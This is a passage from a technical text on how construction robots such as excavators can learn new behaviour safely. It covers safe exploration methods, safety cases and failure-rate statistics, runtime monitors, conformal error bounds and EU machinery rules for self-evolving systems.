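Suppose the carrier drives towards a barrier and brakes at a marked line. The clearance margin is the distance left to the barrier when the carrier stops, and it must not fall below zero. At 0.5 m/s the measured margin is 1.2 metres, with an error of up to 0.1 metres. Engineers know that the margin falls by at most 2 metres for each additional metre per second.

The worst case at 0.5 m/s is a margin of 1.1 metres. At a higher speed v, the margin is therefore at least

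1.1 − 2 · (v − 0.5)

This is at least zero for v ≤ 0.5 + 1.1/2 = 1.05 m/s, so one slow trial certifies every speed up to that limit. The carrier can then test 1.05 m/s and repeat the calculation. The later measurements in this table are invented.

| Speed tested (m/s) | Measured margin (m) | Worst case (m) | Certified up to (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 1.05 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.40 |
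| 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| 1.60 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.70 |

The steps get smaller as the margin shrinks, and they stop where the true margin equals the measurement error. Better measurements would therefore let the carrier go slightly faster. If the engineers were less sure of the brakes and assumed a fall of up to 4 metres, they could certify speeds only up to about 0.78 m/s after the first trial.

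### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to use SafeOpt on a physical robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two gains of a small commercial drone, one for the error in its position and one for its speed. In each trial, the drone had to move one metre to a new position, and the software scored five seconds of flight. A low score usually indicates instability, so they used a minimum score as the safety threshold. The threshold has to be somewhat below the score of the starting gains, because otherwise the algorithm could not certify any neighbouring setting as safe.

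The software could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains, some of which would crash the drone. The starting pair was stable but performed poorly, and lowering the gains further would have made the drone unstable. The first trials were close to this pair, later ones spread out to enlarge the safe region, and the last ones concentrated around the best result. After 30 trials the drone moved quickly and smoothly, and no trial had fallen below the threshold. An ordinary optimiser would have started with the pair whose performance was most uncertain, which was unstable.

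Thirty trials without a failure are encouraging, but by the 3/n rule they would rule out only failure rates above about one in ten, even if the trials were independent. The researchers also simplified the algorithm by dropping the Lipschitz constant, because it was one more number to choose. Instead, they certified a setting as safe whenever the lower edge of the model's error band was above the threshold. Safety then depended entirely on that band, which they set at two standard deviations.

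An excavator could dig efficiently while swinging too close to someone, so a single score is a poor measure of its safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several separate constraints. Engineers could then set one threshold for clearance and another for pressure while the robot optimises its digging speed.

### Getting back

SafeOpt assumes that one trial does not affect the next. This is reasonable for a drone that can return to its starting position. But a carrier that drives down a muddy bank may reach the bottom undamaged but be unable to climb back out.

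Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define exploration as safe if the robot can get home with at least a chosen probability when someone recalls it at any moment. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines this idea with SafeOpt's error bands. A new state must be safe according to the data so far, and the robot must be able to reach it and return from it through safe states.

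Software can work backwards from home to find the states from which a robot can return safely. It starts with the home area, adds every safe state from which one move leads into the set found so far, and repeats this until it finds no more. Suppose a carrier on wet clay can drive down a steep bank into a pit but can climb only gentle slopes, and a gentle ramp leads out on the far side. The software first adds the ramp, then the firm floor from the ramp to the bank, and finally the bank. If an unmeasured strip of soft-looking ground crosses the floor, the software cannot count the strip as safe, so it stops there and the carrier must stay off the bank.

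A robot can get stuck even when a way back exists. If the pit has two ramps, one firm and one soft, and the carrier cannot tell which is which, it may choose the wrong one. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition therefore requires a single return plan that works with high enough probability across all the maps the robot considers possible. Checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large map. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter condition that software can check quickly, although it rules out some safe routes.

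The method was tested on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data covering two square kilometres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in uncertainty about ground heights.

| Required probability of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty |
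|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no required probability of getting home soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than the cautious rovers. Among the cautious rovers, those with a lower required probability explored more. A requirement of 100% was impossible to meet. A 2% chance of losing a rover might be acceptable on Mars, but a construction company would hardly accept a 2% chance of stranding a machine under an unstable bank with workers nearby.

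Heavy machines can also change the ground they must cross to return. An excavator leaves ruts in soft ground, which may make its second crossing harder than its first. The return calculation should use the ground's expected condition after the first crossing.

### Planning with an error band

Predictive control chooses commands by planning a short distance ahead. In each control cycle, software uses a model of the robot to predict the results of many possible command sequences. It picks the best sequence that stays within all limits, sends only the first command to the robot, and plans again from new measurements. In learning-based predictive control, the robot improves the model with data from its own movements.

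For a state x and a command u, the learned model predicts

next state = μ(x, u) ± β · σ(x, u)

The software accepts a plan only if every state in the band is within the safety limits at every step and the plan ends where the robot can stop safely or return. The band widens along the plan because each step starts from the uncertain result of the previous one. As data arrive, σ shrinks and more plans pass.

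For example, the carrier might have to cross five metres of sloping clay above a trench. It slides downhill by an estimated 10 centimetres per metre, but this average could be wrong by 8 centimetres per metre, and bumps can add up to 10 centimetres over the whole crossing. The carrier therefore needs 100 centimetres of room: 50 for the estimated slide, 40 for error in the average and 10 for bumps. After 16 independent crossings, the uncertainty in the average falls to about a quarter, or 2 centimetres per metre, so the carrier needs only 10 centimetres for that error and 70 in total. More data will not remove the effect of the bumps, which differ each time.

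In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), the robot plans only through states that it can reach and return from even on a pessimistic estimate. It avoids unnecessary measurements by exploring only near the edge of this region, where new data could enlarge it. The paper proves that this exploration finishes in finite time.

### Learning on small race cars

Researchers at ETH Zurich reported two hardware results in 2026 using remote-controlled race cars. The software sends the car 60 commands a second, and the car has to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres without hitting them.

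Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that is slow but safe. A new policy drives the car as long as

cost so far + pessimistic cost of the next action and of finishing with the cautious policy < d

If the cost limit is 10 and the car has accumulated a cost of 6, the new policy may continue when the pessimistic estimate of further cost is 3, but the cautious policy takes over when it is 5. More data make the estimate less pessimistic, so the new policy can drive for longer.

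The software trains the new policy inside a learned model of the car. Each simulated run ends where the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy receives only the reward the cautious one would have earned from there, so it learns to avoid triggering the takeover when it can do better on its own. In five repetitions on the real car, the mean cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and the final reward was about twice that of the cautious policy.

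Vignola and colleagues instead use several learned models, each consistent with the data, and require the policy to meet the limit in all of them. Suppose five models predict that the car will pass a tyre with 30, 25, 20, 10 and −5 centimetres to spare. The software rejects the plan because the last model predicts a collision, even though the average margin is 16 centimetres. The method also requires each run to provide enough information, so the car explores only when its best route would provide too little.

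Across three repetitions on a real car, this method kept collision costs within the limit and improved on its starting policy, which came from recorded drives. A version that relied on the average prediction had higher collision costs, and it also broke the safety limit in two simulated tasks. These results support checking every plausible model.

Both experiments limit expected total cost, so a car could still have touched a tyre even if the mean stayed within the limit. Both papers leave limits on individual states to future work. The methods also assume that each run starts afresh, so someone may have to put the car back, which is possible with a small car but not with an excavator that has slid into a trench.

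### Learning on hydraulic machines

Hydraulic machines are harder to use for such experiments because they are strong and respond with a delay. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a single cylinder pressing against a spring. The policy adjusted two gains of an existing controller. A filter changed the valve command slightly when a learned stability test indicated that the force was about to stop following its target.

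Training on the real cylinder gave more accurate force control than training only in simulation or leaving the gains fixed. The filter reduced rapid oscillation and instability, but the researchers say extreme operating conditions are still a challenge. The filter learned its stability test from simulated examples, so there is no proof that the test is right everywhere.

*Precision at Speed* (Canales, Nan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 11.5-ton excavator learned to control its arm from scratch in three separate one-hour runs, without a simulator or human demonstrations. It began with two minutes of random, wave-shaped valve commands. Five neural networks used the resulting data to learn how the joints respond. Twenty-five times a second, a planner then tested 3,000 command sequences on the networks' average prediction. The networks trained again after every ten movements, which makes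 this level 2 adaptation.

After 40 minutes, the arm's average distance from its intended path was below one centimetre in all three runs. The largest errors matter more for safety than the average. In the run that rewarded speed most, the 20-minute model had an average error of 1.4 centimetres but a maximum of 15.5, enough to hit a pipe that the planned path cleared by 10 centimetres. By 40 minutes, the maximum had fallen to 5.5 centimetres.

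The excavator's arm moved only through open air. It had two protections, a barrier that kept the joints within their range and a cap on the valve commands. The cap started at 50% and rose by ten percentage points after each batch of ten movements, reaching 100% after about five minutes of movement. It rose on this schedule however large the errors still were, whereas a rule like SafeOpt's would have raised it only when there was evidence that doing so was safe. Canales and colleagues do not report how many safety violations occurred. As future work, they list adding explicit safety constraints and using disagreement among the networks to guide exploration.

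This is strong evidence that a heavy machine can learn quickly, but weak evidence that it can do so safely near obstacles. Digging would be harder still, because soil resists the machine and varies from scoop to scoop.

### Driving off-road

Research on off-road vehicles has focused more on judging terrain and staying upright than on learning without accidents. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) adds a rollover limit to predictive control. The limit is calculated from the shape of the ground and a model of the vehicle, so the vehicle does not have to find it by trial and error.

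*TravSUITE* (2026) describes tests of a full-size all-terrain vehicle on a snowy course of about 1.4 kilometres, with vegetation and man-made obstacles. The vehicle's software learns from data to estimate how passable the ground is and how uncertain each estimate is. In these tests, the planner used the mean predicted speed for each patch of ground, along with a limit on sideways acceleration. A safe exploration method would instead use the cautious end of the predicted range, at least until the vehicle had crossed similar ground slowly.

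### When the assumptions are wrong

A guarantee of safe exploration holds only if its assumption about smoothness is correct. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants known to them set the error band by rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. The correct formula requires a limit on the function's overall irregularity, which is very hard to derive from practical knowledge. Its bands can also be so wide that the algorithm never explores.

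One proposed algorithm relies for its safety only on limits to the measurement noise and on the Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast a measurement such as clearance can change as a setting such as speed changes. Engineers can at least reason about L physically, as with the carrier's brakes. But some changes on a building site are abrupt. If the carrier's tracks began to slip at 1.2 m/s and this immediately reduced the clearance by a metre, the trial at 1.05 m/s would give no warning and the trial at 1.40 m/s would end in a collision. Soil strength can change just as abruptly at the edge of a buried slab or an old trench, and no reasonable value of L would cover that. Surveys and ground radar have to find such places before the robot reaches them.

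Correct measurements can become unreliable when the ground changes. SafeOpt's proof assumes a fixed function, so a measurement from Monday counts as equally valid on Friday. If rain halved the carrier's braking, stopping from 1.6 m/s would take 64 centimetres more, over twice the margin it had measured. A sensible precaution is to let certificates expire after rain, frost, a change of load or a certain time, and start again from the slowest speed. This works only if the robot detects the change, and it adds testing time.

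**Too many settings** also make these methods impractical, because the number of combinations grows as quickly as it does in reachability analysis. According to Wendl and colleagues, safe Bayesian optimisation, the family to which SafeOpt belongs, works for only a few parameters. Engineers can limit the search to a few settings that matter. For example, the policy in *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) sets only four numbers, which fixed software converts into a bucket path. Neural networks can handle far more settings, but Vignola and colleagues proved their guarantee for Gaussian processes, not for the neural networks they used on the car.

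New code is harder to explore safely than settings, however many there are, because SafeOpt needs a measure of distance between what the robot has tried and what it will try next. A robot usually behaves much the same at two speeds 0.1 m/s apart, but changing one character of its code can make it behave differently, as the reversed sign in Kumar's stacking task showed. A coding agent could safely tune the speed of a routine it has written, but only after the routine has run safely at some speed. No earlier trial can show that this first run will be safe, so the protected core would have to keep the robot slow and far from people during it.

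Finally, safe exploration cannot reach every safe region. Suppose the carrier shakes dangerously between 0.8 and 1.0 m/s but runs smoothly at 1.2. SafeOpt would stop below 0.8 m/s and never find the better speed, because it cannot certify the speeds in between as safe. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee has the same restriction. An engineer who knows about the vibration could supply 1.2 m/s as a second safe starting point, along with a way to pass quickly through the dangerous range. Without such help, the robot will work more slowly than it could, which is better for a heavy machine than risking a dangerous speed.

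### What simulation can and cannot replace

A simulator can replace the trials that would be most dangerous on a site. A simulated excavator can hit pipes and roll down banks thousands of times, so the policy may never need to learn from accidents on the real machine. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Bucket Filling for Autonomous Excavation* showed that a policy trained this way can cope with many real soils. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a method that, with high probability, stays within its safety limits throughout training. Policies trained with it in simulation ran without further training on a humanoid robot and on a small drone, which flew between points without colliding.

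Simulation can also supply the cautious starting policy that safe exploration needs. Wendl and colleagues' race car used one from a physics simulator and then improved it on the real track. Their theory requires a limit u on the simulator's error:

|real response − simulated response| ≤ u

The cautious policy has to be safe for every response that differs from the simulator's prediction by no more than a limit, u. Engineers can find u only by comparing the simulator's predictions with measurements of the real machine. A value of u measured on dry gravel may be too small for wet clay.

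Simulators also leave things out. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025) trained a controller entirely in simulation and lists what was missing, including the delay before the machine responds, sensor noise and a realistic model of the hydraulics. The simulation also gave the controller exact information that a real machine would have to get from cameras. According to the paper, the controller will probably need further training on a real machine, where safe reinforcement learning could reduce hazardous actions.

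Simulation can shorten exploration by showing which unknowns matter. Suppose a planned route is safe for every plausible soil density but fails when the braking rate is below 1.2 m/s². Before taking the route, the robot needs a few slow braking tests on level ground with nobody nearby, but it doesn't need to measure soil density.

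## Keeping the safety case valid as the robot changes

After an excavator measures its braking on wet clay or installs a new digging routine, someone has to decide which of the old reasons for trusting it still hold. This is much easier if engineers have written down each reason and what it depends on.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Industries including nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control use safety cases, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017). Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which Tim Kelly developed in the 1990s. The main claim is at the top and divides into smaller claims until a test, proof or inspection can support each one directly.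 Notes at the side record the assumptions.

### A safety case for working near people

The main claim in the safety case for the imaginary 12-ton excavator with the permission table might be that it will strike a person less than once in a million hours of work in the marked dig area.

Engineers could support this claim with the digging controller's long record of work without striking anyone.

Or they could base the argument on the protected core and its monitor. The main claim then divides into four smaller ones:

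| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The core's own sensors detect anyone approaching the 7 m exclusion zone | Tests with people standing, crouching and partly hidden | The sensors are clean and have no blind spots beyond those in the tests |
| The monitor orders a stop while there is still room to stop | A proof of its switching rule, and tests of the core's software | People move at no more than 1.6 m/s |
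| A bucket moving at 3 m/s stops within 3.75 m of the order | Braking tests with a full bucket at full reach | The ground is nearly level and the load no heavier than in the tests |
| No other software can move the machine or change the core | Inspection of the wiring, and attempts to get around the core | Nobody has added connections or permissions since |

Suppose a coding agent installs the look-again routine, which draws the arm back and approaches a hidden rock from the side. The argument from the test record no longer has any support, because the test hours came from a different program.

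In the other argument, the proof of the switching rule still holds because it covers any command the digging code may send. The wiring inspection still counts, provided the agent received no new permissions. The braking tests still apply if the routine stays within the loads and reaches they covered. The drawn-back arm might hide a strip of ground from a sensor on the cab, so engineers would have to repeat the tests for the detection claim with the arm in that position, which might take a day.

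The second argument stays valid through more changes because most of its evidence concerns parts that the agent cannot edit. Someone still has to check each new digging routine against every assumption, because a routine can break an assumption without changing the core, as the blind spot shows.

### How many hours a test record needs

The rule that n accident-free hours show a rate below about 3/n per hour follows from a simple model of failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treat failures as random events with a constant rate. If the rate is p per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in t hours is

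e^(−p·t)

Engineers who want 95% confidence need a test so long that a machine with rate p would pass it only 5% of the time:

e^(−p·t) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / p ≈ 3/p

To show that an excavator strikes people less than once in a million hours, testers need about three million hours of operation without a strike. A hundred excavators, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 15 years to reach that total. If one of them struck someone during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

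Butler and Finelli, at NASA, examined much stricter targets for aircraft. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take, on average, over a million years with one test system, or 114 years with 10,000.

They also considered whether fixing bugs could shorten the wait. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell steeply as programmers removed the first six bugs. If this trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

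These limits apply to testing a program from the outside. Engineers can collect test hours sooner in a simulator that runs faster than real time, but those hours count only if the simulator is accurate.

### What a code change does to the record

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why even a repair can invalidate a program's past record as evidence of its safety. A fix may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program, though many statistical models assume that every fix works. To be confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, people must be confident that the fix introduced nothing dangerous.

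Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a change to the excavator is harmless, but think that if they are wrong, the excavator might strike someone once in 1,000 hours. The expected rate from this possibility alone is 0.01 × 1/1,000, or one strike in 100,000 hours. That is ten times the target rate, no matter how good the excavator's safety record was before the change.

This also applies to small changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures come from particular combinations of events, so engineers cannot assume that similar programs behave similarly.

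Operating hours logged with the old program can still count partly as evidence that the new one is safe. The whole record carries over if there is a proof that both programs give the same commands for every input, for example after someone has only tidied the code, and if the new program also runs on time.

If the behaviour does change, engineers can try to show that the change affects only part of the work. Suppose the target is one strike in 10,000 hours and the old program has 60,000 clean hours, which limits its rate to half the target. The look-again routine may use up the other half. If it runs for 5% of working time, it may cause at most one strike per 1,000 hours of its own running time, which takes 3,000 clean hours of that routine to show. Starting again would take 30,000 hours of ordinary work. (Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so engineers can be at least 90% confident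 that both hold.)

This saving depends on the routine not affecting the other 95% of the work. A code review could show whether the routine overwrites a shared setting, but not whether it undercuts the ground where the next routine starts.

Littlewood and Strigini add that confidence in a fix grows as the program runs without failure, so the earlier evidence gradually counts again, as long as nobody changes the program in the meantime.

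### How much new evidence the monitor saves

The core's argument also needs some statistics after a change, because the accident rate depends on how often the monitor has to intervene with the new code. If one in 10,000 interventions fails, as assumed earlier, the excavator meets its target only if the monitor has to intervene less than once in 100 hours. To show this by the 3/p rule, the new digging code must work for 300 hours without an intervention, compared with three million hours for the argument from the test record.

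Engineers need about 30,000 successful interventions to establish the figure for the monitor itself. They can stage these with dummies, which would take 500 hours at one a minute. They can reuse the result for the next version of the digging code unless that version causes a harder kind of intervention, such as a stop from an arm position where the sensors have a poor view.

The calculation also depends heavily on how often people enter the exclusion zone. On a crowded site, this might happen every hour, whatever the digging code does. The monitor would then have to fail no more than once in a million interventions, and showing this would take three million staged interventions. A fence that keeps interventions rare may therefore strengthen this safety case more than a better controller would.

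### Arguments completed during use

Calinescu and colleagues developed ENTRUST, a method in which software completes the safety case while the machine works. Before use, engineers model the controller and its surroundings, prove what they can and build a safety case with gaps. After each adaptation, the software checks the new configuration and uses the result to fill the gaps.

The software was tested on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. For every ten metres travelled, the vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors. It had to stop if the software found no suitable configuration within two seconds. When one sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one, the software checked 147 combinations of speed and active sensors. It then switched from the slow sensor to another and raised the speed from 2.8 to 3.2 m/s.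 The old configuration would have produced only 13 measurements per ten metres. Such checks took less than 1.5 seconds.

ENTRUST automatically chooses a configuration, verifies it and updates the safety case, but people still have to choose the requirements, identify the ways the machine can fail and build accurate models. The evidence added during use concerned measurements, energy and cost. The safety requirement was that the software would order the vehicle to stop if it found no suitable configuration, and engineers had proved this before the vehicle started.

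This suits an excavator that chooses among known speeds and routines, although checking time grows exponentially with the number of options. The software would have no model of a newly written routine to check.

### Certificates with conditions

Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, describe conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. An ordinary certificate covers one fixed machine, whereas a ConSert contains several guarantees, each with conditions that the machine checks during use. For the excavator, one guarantee might read:

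full slewing speed = (brakes tested today) AND (ground dry) AND (approved bucket fitted) AND (all sensors working)

If any condition is false, the machine checks the next guarantee, which might limit it to half speed with a larger exclusion zone. The last guarantee has no conditions and allows very little movement.

Schneider and colleagues explain the idea with a tractor that takes its speed and steering commands from a hay baler. The two machines may come from different manufacturers, who cannot test every pairing in advance, so each machine carries its own certificate. Software combines the certificates when the farmer connects the machines. Full automation may then be available everywhere or only away from houses, depending on how reliably the tractor avoids accelerating from a standstill by itself. A map and satellite positioning could determine whether houses are nearby, but they would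 then have to be reliable enough for a safety function.

The software checks and combines the conditions automatically, but safety experts first have to examine the whole argument by hand and issue the certificate. The example has no accident data, and the paper describes ConSerts as not yet mature. The method fails when the certificate omits a relevant condition or a sensor reports one wrongly. Engineers could add the condition that any new digging code has passed the change gate, but the guarantee would then depend on the gate's reliability.

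### Components that learn

Parts of the safety case may rely on neural networks, such as one that recognises people in camera images. For these networks, engineers can follow AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on arguing that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its role. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system's safety, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument.

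AMLAS organises the work but does not automate it. People have to judge, for instance, whether the training images include enough crouching workers, and whether a 99.9% detection rate is high enough given what the rest of the machine does.

If the excavator retrains the network on site, which is level 2 adaptation, the evidence about the old weights no longer applies to the network in use. The requirements may stay the same, but the new data and the new weights both need checking. An automatic test could repeat the measurements overnight, but it could not show whether the new images came mostly from sunny days unless someone had recorded the weather.

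### Evidence generated by machine

The most recent of these methods, described in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026), automates formal proof. An engineer enters each requirement into a template of restricted English. Software translates the requirement into a formal statement and uses a model checker or theorem prover to check it against a RoboChart model of the robot's software. It then replaces the old result in the safety case with the new one. If a proof fails, the failure appears in the safety case, and an engineer has to find the cause.

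They applied the method to four robots. Translating the requirements and inserting the results took less than 0.7 seconds per robot, excluding the proofs. An engineer took five to ten minutes to fill in a template for each requirement, but no longer had to write the formal statement, which takes another three to ten minutes, or update the case by hand.

The examples also show that people still have to judge whether a requirement is strict enough, because proof tools don't check this. One robot, which delivers mail between offices, was required to have a less than 50% chance of running out of power at any given office. The model checker correctly confirmed that it met this very weak requirement at all eight offices.

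Another robot removes screws from laptops and adapts when it encounters a new type. The tools checked, among other things, that its planning software can reach the step where it makes a plan and never gets stuck. These checks are evidence that the software works as designed, but they do not show that any particular plan is safe.

Yan and colleagues propose using their method in the Legitimate step of RoboSAPIENS, so that a robot would update its safety case before installing a change. If a coding agent wrote a digging routine in Python, someone would first have to produce a RoboChart model and show that it matched the code.

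The evidence so far comes from small demonstrations. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several robot projects and still lists assurance after implementation as an open problem for a robot that grasps space debris. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, 2025) describes a workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, where participants were willing to plan the safety evidence from the start of a design. The workshop report also suggests standard example cases that developers could adapt.

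### Checking that the machine still fits its model

A safety case can also become invalid if an assumption stops being true, even when the software hasn't changed. The braking claim, for example, assumes that the bucket slows at 2 m/s².

ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University, turns such assumptions into checks. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the machine and prove it safe. Software then derives conditions on the measurements that hold whenever the real motion fits the model. For braking, with speeds measured a time T apart, the condition is

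speed now ≤ previous speed − 2 · T

At ten checks a second, a bucket braking from 3 m/s must slow to 2.8 m/s or less by the next check. If it is still moving at 2.85 m/s, it is slowing at only 1.5 m/s² instead of the required 2 m/s², and the proof no longer applies.

ModelPlex can also check each command from an unverified controller before the machine carries it out, so it suits digging code that changes. Its main result is a theorem that the proof about the model also covers the real machine as long as all the checks pass. People have to write the model and decide which deviations are small enough to tolerate.

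A check may fail too late to prevent an accident. If the excavator brakes at 1.5 m/s², it needs an exclusion zone of 8.5 metres, not 7, but the check can detect this only after braking has started. A person walking towards the bucket from seven metres away would already be inside the larger zone when the warning came. A brake test each morning with nobody nearby would reveal the problem earlier.

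### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

An anomaly detector learns what normal camera images look like and raises an alarm when a new one differs too much. This is useful because no one can write an equation for everything a camera might show. One common design trains a network to compress normal images and reconstruct them. The network tends to reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly, so a large error suggests that the scene is unlike the images it was trained on. The excavator could then slow down or signal for a person to look.

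A detector that flags unfamiliar scenes might raise an alarm over a harmless new advertising banner, yet miss a trench wall that is about to collapse because it looks like every other trench wall. It can also misjudge how familiar a scene is. In a 2018 experiment, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained image models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models then gave higher typicality scores to pictures of house numbers than to the training photographs.

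False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. At ten images a second, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 images gives 36 alarms an hour. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several unusual images in a row, but the detector then responds more slowly.

After the robot modifies itself, its new look-again routine may move the arm into positions that the camera has rarely recorded, and the detector may treat the arm as an anomaly. If engineers retrain the detector on images from the new routine, they have to make sure that those images contain no hazards, or the detector will learn to accept the hazards as normal.

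### Error bounds from past mistakes

Conformal prediction puts an error bound on the output of almost any model, including a neural network. Suppose a network estimates how far away people are. Engineers collect 999 new examples with known distances and sort the network's errors from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 0.4 metres, the next error will be no larger than 0.4 metres with a probability of at least 99%. The excavator can enlarge its exclusion zone by 0.4 metres.

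In general, for n examples and an accepted failure probability α, the bound is the error at position

k = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up

The proof holds even if the network is inaccurate, though the bound is then larger. It assumes that the new case comes from the same conditions as the examples, meaning that any order of the n + 1 cases would have been equally likely. Fog, a new camera position or a retrained network breaks this assumption. A new digging routine can also break it if it makes the machine view people from other angles.

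A 99% bound is also weak protection for people. At ten estimates a second, about 360 errors an hour could exceed it. A bound that fails once in 10,000 cases needs at least 9,999 examples, which must include people the network missed completely, even though no finite error bound can cover them. The probability is an average over all cases, so the bound could often fail for crouching workers even if it almost always holds for standing ones. Engineers should check such groups separately.

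### Adding a constraint in plain language

People on a site often know about hazards that the software has no record of. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets a person add a forbidden area by describing it, for example as the area surrounded by caution tape. An image model draws a box around the described object, and the system uses a depth camera to convert the box into an area on the floor. The software adds this area to the places the robot must avoid and updates its safety filter by reachability analysis, starting from the previous solution to save time.

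In tests in two simulated homes and on a small wheeled robot, only this method avoided both the ordinary obstacles and the described areas. On the real robot, a planner without the instruction drove through the taped area and reached its goal in 17.6 seconds. The robot with the updated filter went around the area and took 26.2 seconds. A planner that received the instruction but had no safety filter hit an obstacle.

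The size of the forbidden area depended heavily on the person's wording. When they described an exercise area as an "exercise station", the forbidden area came out about four times too large. When they described it as "floormat and weights", the forbidden area was only 83% of the true area's size, which is the more dangerous mistake. One update took three seconds, and when the instruction came late, the robot could not avoid the area completely, only leave it as fast as possible.

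Instructions in this system only add forbidden areas, which is useful for an excavator because a misunderstood sentence may stop the work but cannot remove an existing protection. However, the object has to be visible to the image model. If a worker warned about a cable under the gravel, the model would have nothing to draw a box around, so someone would have to mark the cable on the map or put tape above it. Santos and colleagues also say that the image model needs calibration before people can rely on it.

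### Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

All these checks protect only the assumptions that someone has identified, and language models may help engineers find more. *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2025) used ten models to list what could be uncertain about each of four industrial robots, based on the robots' requirements. Eight practitioners agreed with 63% to 88% of the answers, depending on the robot and the model. They also said that some of the uncertainties were realistic and new to them.

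In their 2026 study, Sartaj and colleagues tested a more interactive version of the tool with 16 practitioners. A practitioner asks about a possible uncertainty, and the language model classifies it, for example by its source, its severity and whether a failure would spread to other parts. The practitioner can then score the answer, add an example from experience or suggest a better category. Participants rated the structured prompts highest, at 4.25 out of 5, and the model's answers lower, at 3.56. One complaint was that the model sometimes produced a new answer when asked to improve the old one.

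Practitioners' agreement is an imperfect measure of whether the model's warnings are right. In the 2025 study, developers often could not judge problems that arise in operation, and operators could not judge problems that arise in design, so they disagreed or stayed neutral. A true warning could therefore score badly. More importantly, practitioners rated only the items on the list, so a hazard that both they and the model had missed would not affect the score. A stronger test would give the model the original requirements of machines that later had accidents and count how many of the causes it listed. This would require a model that had not been trained on the accident reports.

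An engineer could use such a tool to list what the excavator's look-again routine might change. If the list included the arm blocking a sensor, the engineer could add this to the safety case and test it the same day. But if the list left this out, the engineer could not treat the omission as evidence that the sensor's view was clear.

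## Law and standards for machines that change after sale

Engineers may accept the safety case for an excavator that has rewritten its digging code, but the law determines who may sell the machine, who has to check it and who pays if it hurts someone. Some of the most detailed rules on this are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Its preamble describes machinery that can learn new actions and work in unstructured places such as construction sites.

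### Getting a machine onto the EU market

Before selling a machine in the EU, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, meet the safety requirements in Annex III, write technical documentation and sign a declaration that the machine complies. Makers of most machines, including ordinary excavators, can do all of this themselves.

The European Union's regulation also requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products, to assess six categories of product. Two of these categories cover safety components and systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure a safety function. One covers components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine.

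A safety function protects against a risk and could increase that risk if it fails. Stopping the excavator when someone comes within seven metres is a safety function, but choosing an efficient path for the bucket usually is not. In a complete machine, the notified body assesses only the self-evolving safety system. If the manufacturer builds in a component that is already certified, the machine does not need another certificate for that component.

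### Limits on what a machine may learn

Annex III applies whether or not a notified body takes part. Its record-keeping rule for self-evolving control systems is limited to safety functions, but its other rules for these systems cover an excavator's digging code as well as its stop function.

The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If the task is to dig a marked trench, an excavator may find a new way to dig it, but it may not start clearing rubble on the other side of the site.

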